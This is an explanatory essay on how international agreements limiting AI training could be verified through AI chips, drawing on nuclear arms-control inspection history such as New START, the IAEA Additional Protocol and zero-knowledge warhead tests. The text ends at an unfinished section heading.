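# Verifying what AI chips are used for: inspection that protects secrets, and verification systems that start incomplete

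## The problem, and two preparations proposed in 2023

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear arms control depends on it. Satellites photograph missile bases, inspectors measure uranium stocks, and a worldwide network of sensors detects test explosions. Governments or companies may want something similar if they agree to limit how they develop or run the most powerful AI systems but do not trust one another to comply.

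*Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control, uses a hypothetical agreement of this kind as a test case. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. Support for limits of some kind has spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, but they too want the United States to speed up work on technology for checking agreements between parties that distrust each other.

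Two studies from the spring of 2023 laid out what that technology would have to do. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked what the nuclear record implies for AI. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to check large training runs through the chips that carry them out. (Chinchilla was a language model of the previous year.)

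### Why the chips

Developers make AI models out of data, algorithms and computation. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide very easily, but computation requires machines. The most important are AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue for concentrating on these chips because physical objects are easier to control than datasets or algorithms, and because the chips far outperform other hardware at AI work.

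Few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Records of who owns which chips can therefore start at the factory.

Large-scale use is also hard to conceal entirely. Shavit describes training runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, which requires a sizeable organisation. It is easier to conceal what the chips are computing. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data. A person standing beside a running server without special tools can learn almost nothing about what it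 is computing.

### Inspection access, declarations and commitments

Checking the chips therefore requires inspection access, which is an agreed right to enter a site, examine its hardware or attach instruments to it. This access can range from counting chips to opening a server, reading a chip's serial number and looking for signs of tampering. Inspectors may also attach instruments, such as a power meter or a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, or take away records, such as logs of a chip's activity.

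The openness that would show inspectors a state is complying may also leave that state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Some chip owners would prefer to keep inspectors out of the building. For them, Shavit suggests sending the selected chips to a neutral site after the owner has removed sensitive parts such as storage.

Researchers call the party whose hardware is examined the prover, and the party that examines it the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state has both roles. The prover starts with a declaration of what chips it has, where they are and what they are doing. A workload is any job that chips carry out. Training is a workload that makes or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is a workload that runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same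 chips can do either, so counting them cannot show whether a state is keeping to a limit on training.

A prover may be willing to declare that it trained a certain model and quite unwilling to show the data. Cryptography offers a partial way round this in the commitment, which usually relies on a hash function. Such a function turns data of any length into a short code. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, or to get from the code back to the text except by guessing. (Guessing works for a single word, so for short data a prover adds a long random number before hashing.)

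Suppose the prover gives the verifier the full code for "hello" on Monday but keeps the word secret. If the verifier demands the word on Friday, the prover can produce only "hello", because any other text would give a different code. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same procedure to a data centre. The prover stores the plain data and the verifier holds the commitments. The verifier can later demand that a random subset of the data be evaluated in a secure facility.

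A prover can commit to a forged log as easily as to an honest one, so a commitment can show that a record hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but not that the record is true. How much a commitment proves therefore depends heavily on where the hashing takes place. Shavit proposed hashing in the chip's own control software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing in network taps on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world.

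### Three separate questions

A verifier who wants to know whether a prover is keeping to a limit on the use of chips has three things to find out:

1. Are the declared chips present and intact?
2. Is the declared work what those chips really do?
3. Are there undeclared chips elsewhere?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A data centre may hold exactly the chips on its owner's list, all undamaged, while the owner uses them to train a model that the parties have banned. A state may allow every test at its declared sites and still keep another site secret.

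Baker's plan for chip accounting was meant to detect two kinds of violation: many advanced chips at undeclared locations and, at declared locations, many chips without the design features that the treaty required. His follow-up, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), also covers the work that the chips do. Verifiers would have to confirm that a model was produced in the way its developer claims and has the properties that the rules require. They would also have to confirm that the declared jobs account for the whole capacity of the known data centres. Otherwise a prover could describe an innocent workload truthfully and run a forbidden one during hours it did not declare.

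Inspection access can help a great deal in verifying declared chips, but it does little to find hidden ones. That search depends on satellites, intelligence services, sales records and whistleblowers, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which had located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of the remaining chips have no known owner. Some of these could be concealed, though the gap in public knowledge does not prove that any are.

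Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Shavit calculates that about 80 H100s running at full theoretical speed for a year would supply all the computation that went into PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about sites already under monitoring, partly because the parties can, as a crude last resort, have the power cut if inspectors cannot resolve a doubt.

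### When cheating stops paying

To set a standard for how good the checking has to be, Shavit borrows from cryptography the concept of a covert adversary, a prover who may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Against such a prover, the verifier has to make discovery likely enough, but doesn't have to make cheating impossible. The verifier treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. If a state is prepared to violate an agreement openly or withdraw from it, verification can at most give the other states warning.

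A simple condition describes when a covert adversary will hold back. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *L* the cost to the cheater of being caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If the loss from being caught, *L*, is twice the gain from cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 50% to deter cheating. This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even after being caught. If inspectors catch the cheater early enough to wipe out the gain, a chance above one third is enough. Inspections therefore need to be fast as well as thorough. Deterrence also depends on the size of *L*, which depends on what the other parties are willing to do to a violator.

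Deterrence depends on how likely the prover thinks it is to be caught. Baker assumes that experts will examine any high-stakes verification system closely and that the parties will recognise a weak one as weak. A weak system deters less, makes it less likely that anyone stops a violation in time, and gives an honest state a reason to cheat first, for fear that others are about to.

Repeated inspections can make up for a modest chance of detection, provided that their results are independent. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each month of uncovering a violation. If the months are independent, the chance that they miss it for a whole year is 0.7¹², or 1.4%, so they have a 98.6% chance of catching it. Now suppose the prover relies on a single trick, such as a forged log, and the inspectors apply the same test every month. There is a 30% chance that the test exposes the trick, in which case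 it does so in the first month, and a 70% chance that it never will. After a year the chance of detection is still 30%. If the penalty is twice the gain from cheating, the prover would lose on average by cheating in the first case but come out ahead on average in the second.

Random sampling does not remove this problem. Shavit's example calculations aim for a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating chip from a forbidden training run, and choosing chips at random makes it hard to keep the incriminating ones out of the sample. But sampling does not help if the same forgery passes the same test on every chip. Adding a different kind of check does help. If a second method also had a 30% chance of success and shared no weakness with the first, the total would rise to 51%. For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network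 taps, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

### Baker's argument

Baker's 2023 study, which he wrote mainly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, covers only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. It leaves aside small-scale training and whether a treaty would be a good idea.

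The argument assumes that manufacturers would build mechanisms into AI chips that make their use checkable, and that inspectors would confirm that those mechanisms were present and undamaged. Baker took this assumption from Shavit. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly halts the work at random moments, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory into the prover's own storage, and records a hash of the copy for the verifier. The moments have to be random, or the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The prover also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The verifier uses supply-chain records to identify which chips exist, and inspectors later examine a random sample of them, matching serial numbers, collecting the hashes and looking for tampering. The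 prover must then show, without revealing the transcript, that the training it describes would have produced the weights behind each hash.

Shavit acknowledged several weaknesses in his design. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors have to look for damage afterwards. The firmware cannot easily distinguish training an AI model from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. The industry had also already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design needs.

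Baker assumed that such checks can work and asked what states would object to. He identified eleven pressures on negotiators in nuclear talks and concluded that, for AI, the serious problems would be secrecy, cost, and the lack of law and precedent. He gave the other pressures less weight. For example, inspections need not infringe privacy rights if inspectors visit data centres rather than homes.

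Baker's next premise is that each of these objections arose in the nuclear case, and that states overcame each one in at least one agreement. He calls a difficulty manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced an equal or greater one, and the system succeeded. On secrecy, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. On cost, he roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. On law and precedent, he finds that each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one.

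Baker proposed two preparations to bring AI verification to that position. The first is to develop private, secure and acceptably priced methods of checking hardware that inspectors can access, which would answer the objections about secrecy and cost. The second is to set up an initial verification system that is openly incomplete but has the legal powers and precedents, now missing, to let the parties close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. This might also ease the other worries, because governments could learn while the stakes were low that they can live with inspection. Baker concludes that with both preparations in place, the foreseeable challenges of verifying rules on large-scale training would mostly be ones that states have handled before.

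The historical premise supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Baker tests the objections one at a time, and a precedent for overcoming each does not establish that a single AI agreement could overcome them all. War on the Rocks adds that every added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, so progress on one problem can make another worse. Baker also thought that states would tolerate less burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, since AI security ranked low among their priorities. The calls for a slower pace in 2026 suggest that AI security is becoming a higher priority for the heads of AI companies, but they do not show what any government would accept.

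The technical assumption has changed more than the rest of the argument. Baker and colleagues now treat mechanisms inside the chip as one layer among six. They value taps and sensors partly because owners could add some versions to existing hardware, including the older chips that Shavit's design cannot cover. They still expect that a determined state could get round both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues likewise judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, though they think a few years of serious effort would probably change that. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, reasons that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors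 and satellites, and that owners could turn them back on once working verification tools existed.

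## How arms inspectors examined secret weapons without learning their design

An inspector who sees enough of a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also see how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff between transparency and security is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though limits would save both sides money. The owner of a data centre would face the same tradeoff, and arms inspectors have spent decades looking for ways to ease it.

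### What inspections give away

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to find out. The first state keeps to a limit if *p* × *L* > *G*, the condition for deterrence given earlier. *L* can be no larger than the total saving from avoiding an arms race or a war, because the other state will not pay more than that for compliance. A secret attempt can come to light in two ways. It may succeed, in which case the new weapons become known, or the other state may detect it before it succeeds. If λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an unfinished one, then

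*p* = λ + (1 − λ)τ.

Suppose the saving is worth 10, the expected gain from a secret attempt is 4, and λ is 10%. Then *p* has to exceed 40%. If spies and satellites would detect an unfinished attempt 10% of the time (τ = 10%), *p* is only 19%. Inspections that raise τ to 40% would raise *p* to 46%, which is enough.

But inspections may also reveal things that would affect the course of a war. If they give the inspecting state a big enough advantage, it does better by attacking than by honouring the agreement. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements only when states can watch each other well enough from outside, or when the inspections they need reveal little beyond whether a state is complying.

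Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could easily see it. The powers did not agree to limit aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and trained men could switch to military use so quickly that only inspectors could have confirmed compliance. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its Admiralty feared they would discover how low the country's stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

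Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed in 1963 while the two sides were still arguing over inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a figure from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

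After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal weapons programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this tradeoff between inspection and Saddam's security, there would have been no war in 2003. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of his motives, but can't show what Washington would have done if he had given inspectors full access.

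The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections that protected secrets in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. Satellites could not keep track of these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed inspecting a single production site, using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This better procedure helped make the agreement possible, as did a change in how much Soviet leaders valued secrecy. They had decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting its strength.

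### Covers, escorts and factory gates

American inspectors first visited an operating base for these missiles on 1 July 1988, according to Gottemoeller's *New START*, and a Soviet team arrived at an air base in California the same day. At factories, the monitors stayed outside the fence. Baker describes teams of 30 who lived beside missile plants in the other country. Fence sensors or cameras confirmed that large objects left only through agreed gates, where the monitors measured or weighed anything big enough to hold a banned missile and X-rayed it when they had to. This let them check what left the plant without seeing the production line.

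New START, a US-Russian treaty of 2010, went further and let inspectors count the warheads on an individual missile. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* lays down the procedure, which at a separate viewing site runs roughly as follows. (The host is the state under inspection, or the prover in the terms used for chips.)

1. The inspectors look over the enclosed space where the host will prepare the front of the missile, to make sure that it contains no other warheads. They then watch or seal the exits.
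2. Out of their sight, the host's crew puts a cover over each warhead. The inspectors have already seen the covers, and have measured any with a fixed shape.
3. Each inspector gets up to 15 minutes to view the covered warheads, from a spot that the escort chooses, no more than five metres away.
4. The inspectors check the space again for warheads that the crew might have taken off the missile.

The inspectors come away with a number. The covers, which could be soft or rigid, hide the shape of the warhead.

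Escorts controlled the inspectors' movements throughout the visit. The inspectors brought tape measures, torches, compasses and pocket calculators, and the host could impound any item that seemed to have another function. The inspectors could not use their own electronic devices at the site. If they wanted a photograph of something they had doubts about, the two sides agreed on the angle, and an escort took the picture with the host's camera and printed it, so the host knew exactly which images left the base.

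A cover that hides the shape of a warhead might also hide how many warheads are under it. According to a document published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Russia agreed under START I, the earlier treaty, to extra measurements, visual checks and seals for the covers on its SS-25 missiles. These were meant to confirm that the crew had fitted the cover the same way as in a previous demonstration.

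The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, works inside plants that hold commercial and military secrets. States have let its inspectors and cameras near centrifuges, whose design would help anyone trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. The safeguards Baker lists include cameras that do not transmit live pictures out of the plant. Baker also quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970 and no complaint of one from any government. The agency was reporting on itself, and governments could not have complained about spying they did not detect, but they kept admitting its inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party of this kind could in principle remove the tradeoff between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, provided that both sides trust it to report cheating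 and keep everything else to itself. Spies penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which shows how a third party can lose that trust.

These procedures worked partly because inspectors needed so little from their instruments. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) explains that past treaties between the United States and Russia concentrated on missiles and other delivery systems and did not limit all warheads directly. Nobody had to prove that an object under a cover was a real warhead. If the host declared that an object was not nuclear, it had to demonstrate this, and could use a neutron detector. An escort placed the detector between seven centimetres and two metres from the object and took two readings. If the average stayed below an agreed threshold, the object passed. The inspectors could see the readings because a non-nuclear object had no nuclear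 secrets to reveal.

### Instruments that show only pass or fail

A treaty that limited warheads themselves, including those in storage or awaiting dismantlement, would be harder to verify. Inspectors would need to know that a sealed container held a genuine warhead, because otherwise the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the real one. They could check by measuring radiation from the container, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design.

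Engineers developed the information barrier so that inspectors could check a weapon without learning its design. A detector measures the object inside a closed system, a processor compares the measurement with agreed criteria, and the only output is a green or red light. In an attribute check, the criteria are general properties, such as containing weapons-grade plutonium and having more than an agreed mass of it. In a template check, the object's radiation pattern is compared with that of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

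An attribute check needs no reference warhead, but a lump of plutonium with the right composition and mass would pass it. A template check is much harder to fool, but somebody has to establish that the reference warhead is genuine and guard it. An electronic template check also has to store a secret measurement for comparison.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA used the attribute approach in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Its engineers developed prototypes that checked the presence, isotopic composition and mass of plutonium in secret forms. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 and built a prototype barrier that measured gamma rays and showed a red or green light. They also rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state. Neither project led to a device that rival states use to verify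 warheads.

The obstacle was that both sides had to trust the device's electronics. The host had to be sure that the device would not store or leak the measurement, and the inspector had to be sure that it would not show a green light for a fake weapon. Neither could trust a device the other had built. Building it together did not solve the problem, since either side might tamper with a component before assembly. The inspector also could not take the device home afterwards and pull it apart, because by then it had measured a secret weapon.

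Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make an inspection system considerably more complex, and so harder for either side to approve. Engineers have no accepted method of proving that an electronic device contains no hidden weakness. Researchers have shown that a chip maker could plant a flaw by changing the impurities in the silicon, without adding circuitry or changing the visible layout. After some three decades of work on shared electronics for nuclear inspections, nothing more complex than very simple purpose-built chips has come close to satisfying both sides.

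New START's neutron detectors were a partial exception. Before the first use, the inspecting side had to provide an example of each model for the host to examine or buy, and the host could later partly dismantle the sets that arrived for inspections. This was workable for a detector whose readings both sides were allowed to see, but a side that isn't allowed to see a device's readings has far less to check.

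Pomper and colleagues propose a system that avoids measuring warheads where possible. It would give each warhead a cryptographic identifier and track the warhead through the records and equipment the armed forces already use to move and store it. The owner could report some of the data only as hashes. They demonstrated the approach in December 2022. They still consider it highly intrusive to check whether a container holds a warhead.

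### A test that never records the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) proposed a template check that produces no secret measurements to protect. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their test, a source fires fast neutrons through an object at an array of detectors. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the counts form an image, rather like an X-ray. To hide this image, the host secretly loads the detectors with counts beforehand. Princeton Alumni Weekly compares these preloaded counts to a photographic negative.

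If the warhead is genuine, every detector in the array reads 100 after the exposure. The host knows that 40 neutrons will pass through the warhead to one detector, so it preloads that detector with a count of 60. Only 10 will reach another detector, behind a denser part of the warhead, so the host preloads that one with 90. The inspector sees a blank image and cannot tell that one detector received 40 neutrons and the other 10.

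Now suppose the object is a fake with some material missing, and it lets 55 neutrons through to the first detector. With the correct preload of 60, the total is 115. The host could disguise this with a preload of 45 if it knew which detectors the inspector would put behind the fake. But the host has to prepare two arrays of detectors before the inspector chooses at random which to use on the object under test and which on the reference warhead.

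| Host's preloads | Inspector uses array 1 on the reference and array 2 on the fake | Inspector uses array 2 on the reference and array 1 on the fake |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in both | 100 and 115: caught | 100 and 115: caught |
| 60 in array 1, 45 in array 2 | 100 and 100: passes | 85 and 115: caught |
| 45 in both | 85 and 100: caught | 85 and 100: caught |

A cheating host's best option is to give the arrays different preloads, which escapes detection half the time in a single round. Over five rounds with fresh preloads and independent choices, the chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32, about 3%. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The host has to fix its preloads before it learns the inspector's choice, just as a commitment fixes a prover's data before the verifier asks to see them.

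Real counts also vary by chance, usually by about the square root of the total. A detector that should count 100 will often count 90 or 110, so a count of 115 would be weak evidence of a fake. Glaser's simulations therefore used totals of up to 5,000, where the usual variation is about 71. With the same proportions as before, the fake would give 5,750. The extra 750 is more than ten times the usual variation.

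The variation could itself reveal the secret. If every preload were exactly 60, only the warhead's count, which averages 40, would vary, and an inspector who saw enough totals could work out that average from their spread. The host can prevent this by varying the preload too, as a neutron count averaging 60 would vary. The totals then vary like any neutron count averaging 100, whatever share came from the warhead.

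The detectors need no electronics during the exposure. They contain a gel in which neutrons produce bubbles, and the inspector can count the bubbles afterwards because the total is not secret. If the equipment works as planned, an honest host reveals nothing, but a host that presents a fake risks revealing how the fake differs from the reference, and that difference may itself be secret.

Practical problems remained. In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, Glaser said that the neutron source had to be stable enough to expose both objects equally, and that his team needed to find out whether fresh bubbles looked different from preloaded ones. If they did, an inspector could count only the fresh bubbles and recover the image. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal and warned that keeping the reference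 warhead under continuous watch between inspections would be a burden. Its reviewers found the last-minute choice of preloads and equipment more promising, and thought other verification systems could use it.

The first evidence came from calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues, then reported a physical test. They used bubble detectors to confirm that two arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The experiment supports the physics of the comparison, but it did not involve a real warhead, a reference that both sides had guarded for years, or a host that was trying to cheat.

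### What carries over to chips

The nuclear record supports Baker's claim that states can tolerate inspectors close to their secrets, but it gives less support to the hope that inspectors can examine the secrets themselves. Counting chips in a data centre resembles counting covered warheads, which states have done for years. Checking what the chips compute is more like confirming that a warhead is genuine, because the evidence is in the data and the model that the owner wants to hide. Nuclear researchers built prototypes and ran experiments for confirming warheads, but they produced no working inspection system between rivals.

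A leak could also harm the owner of a model more than the owner of a warhead. A state that learned something about a rival's warhead would still need the material and factories to build one, but someone who copied a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had suitable chips.

Nuclear inspectors also had an easier task because the objects they inspected changed little between visits. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had opened a container or moved a missile. Inspectors never had to verify how a state was using its computers. A chip can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one instantly and look the same afterwards. The verifier therefore needs a record made while the chip is working, and some reason to believe it.

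Civilian and military uses are also difficult to separate. War on the Rocks uses an example from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise from outside, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre falls somewhere between the two because the site is conspicuous, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces.

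Even a small amount of compliance data could reveal more than the inspected party intended. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so it does not always make agreements easier. For AI, an essay in War on the Rocks suggests that repeated reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better tools. The essay therefore argues that the inspected party should be able to check what a monitoring system collects, keeps and discloses, but it treats whether this is feasible against a hostile state as conjecture. New START's escorts had a similar safeguard for photographs because they took and printed the pictures themselves, but a few prints are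 far easier to check than a continuous flow of data.

The warhead test suggests ways around the problem of trust. Its inspector makes a random choice only after the host has committed, and neither side has to trust a complicated device that the other could have altered. Some data centre designs follow the same approach. Each side uses its own computers, and the two share only simple optical parts that both can examine. Unlike radiography, computation can be verified without guarding a reference object for years, if the verifier can rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, or check a mathematical proof that the work was done correctly.

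## How weak arms-control inspections were strengthened, and when they were not

Baker's second preparation is a verification system that starts with known gaps. He bases it on his finding that the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. This happened with civilian nuclear material, American and Soviet missiles, and nuclear tests, but not with biological weapons. Some of the strongest systems have since collapsed.

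### From research reactors to all declared plants

The United States, Britain and Canada declared in 1945 that countries must accept inspection before sharing in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Many governments resented the idea. David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the IAEA, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that it seemed almost outrageous for unknown foreigners, perhaps from an enemy country, to demand entry to a state's most advanced facilities.

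The IAEA's first checks, which it calls safeguards, were correspondingly modest. The 1961 rules covered only research reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The agency needed the host government's consent to each inspector and had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The government chose the inspector's route into and out of the country.

The Soviet Union had opposed even this, but it reversed its policy in 1963. Between 1965 and 1968, the agency extended the rules to reactors of every size and to plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel. The rules still applied mostly to individual plants and shipments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The standard text for these safeguards, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, followed in 1971.

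As coverage widened, inspectors lost some of their freedom. The rules of the 1960s did not limit where they could go inside a plant. When the leading industrial states without nuclear weapons realised they too would have to open all their plants, they objected that these rules left too much to the agency's discretion. The 1971 text confined routine inspections to agreed points in each plant, lowered the maximum number of visits and listed the tasks inspectors could perform.

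### Why the agreements missed Iraq's programme

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. The agency had few ways to find a plant that the state left out. Its staff had speculated about secret plants in the 1960s, so the gap was not an oversight. Baker collects several explanations from historians, most of whom cite little evidence. In these accounts, negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also considered wide-ranging searches politically unacceptable, and the IAEA had no good method of searching.

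The 1971 text allowed special inspections when routine ones left doubts. The agency hardly ever used them, because governments came to regard them as appropriate only when there was already credible evidence of a violation, so asking for one was close to an accusation. Inspectors therefore kept to declared material in declared places. Experts spent much of the late 1970s and 1980s arguing over whether inspectors could trace small losses of plutonium in a large German or Japanese reprocessing plant. Fischer called this preoccupation "mufomania", after the accountants' term "material unaccounted for".

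Meanwhile Iraq was trying to build a bomb. Part of its secret programme was close to the research sites the IAEA was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Baker concludes that the programme nearly succeeded and that the world learned of it in 1991 only because a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

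The IAEA could make some changes at once, without states ratifying anything, because it found that its existing agreements already gave it powers it had not been using. It could require states to hand over the designs of new plants earlier, and it could take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the particles for traces of nuclear material. In the same decade it started to use satellite images, which it considered the existing agreements to allow as well.

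### The Additional Protocol, one state at a time

The agency needed new consent from states to gain wider powers. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text that each state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must declare every building on a nuclear site, including those that hold no nuclear material, which closes the gap that Iraq had used. It must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors do not need evidence of a violation to request access. They can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although a state that is unable to admit them for sampling may offer another way to settle the question.

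In return, the IAEA inspects a country's declared plants less often once it is satisfied that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

Fischer warned in 1997 that the Protocol was "not self-executing", since the agency would have to negotiate it with one government after another. But he was hopeful, because he saw much less mistrust than the 1971 agreement had faced. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that the pace varied widely. Australia signed in September 1997 and had its protocol in force by December. Armenia signed six days after Australia, but its protocol did not enter into force until 2004. The IAEA's board approved Algeria's text in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

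By then 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both agreements in force, and another 47 had only the older one, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The IAEA (2025) counted 138 with both in June 2025, and Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026. After almost three decades, about a quarter of these states are still outside the strengthened system.

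States that have not adopted the Additional Protocol are within their rights, because governments do not generally read the NPT as requiring it. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a 2023 resolution of the IAEA's members that calls adoption a state's "sovereign decision". Russia supports universal adoption but opposes making it compulsory. Another objection is that states without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while the nuclear powers neglect their own duty to disarm.

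Adoption also starts a long evaluation, because the IAEA has to study a whole country before it will conclude that all the nuclear material there is in peaceful use. Baker found that for 2021 the IAEA had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements. According to a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), 75 states had received that conclusion and 63 were still waiting. The share still waiting was a little over 45% in both years.

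### From satellites to inspections between the superpowers

The first agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear forces, the SALT I accords of 1972, had no inspections because the Soviet Union, fearing espionage, refused to allow them. Each side instead watched the other from outside with its own satellites, radar and other instruments, known as national technical means. This worked fairly well for missile silos, which are large and do not move.

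The INF Treaty of 1987 brought inspectors to missile bases and factories, but only for intermediate-range missiles. The START I treaty of 1991 extended inspections to the long-range missiles on which both countries' security depended most. It also made each country's satellites and radar more useful for monitoring the other. It required different types of missile to have features that observers could tell apart, and it banned most encryption and jamming of the data that missiles transmit during test flights.

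The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 was a step backwards. It set lower limits on warheads but had no verification of its own, and its limits formally applied for a single day. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russia's compliance once START I lapsed. New START, of 2010, restored inspections but simplified them. It dropped the permanent teams at factory gates, which had been expensive and found little, and replaced START I's many types of inspection with two. Inspectors also now counted the warheads on a missile directly, whereas START I had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile.

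Baker takes this series of treaties as evidence that experience with inspections at lower stakes makes stricter ones acceptable. The order of events fits, but there were only a few treaties, and the politics between the two countries changed at the same time. Soviet leaders had begun to care less about secrecy before the INF Treaty, so experience with inspections can't explain why they accepted the first ones. Experience better explains START I, whose negotiators could draw on procedures that both militaries had tried.

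### Test-ban sensors that did not wait for the treaty

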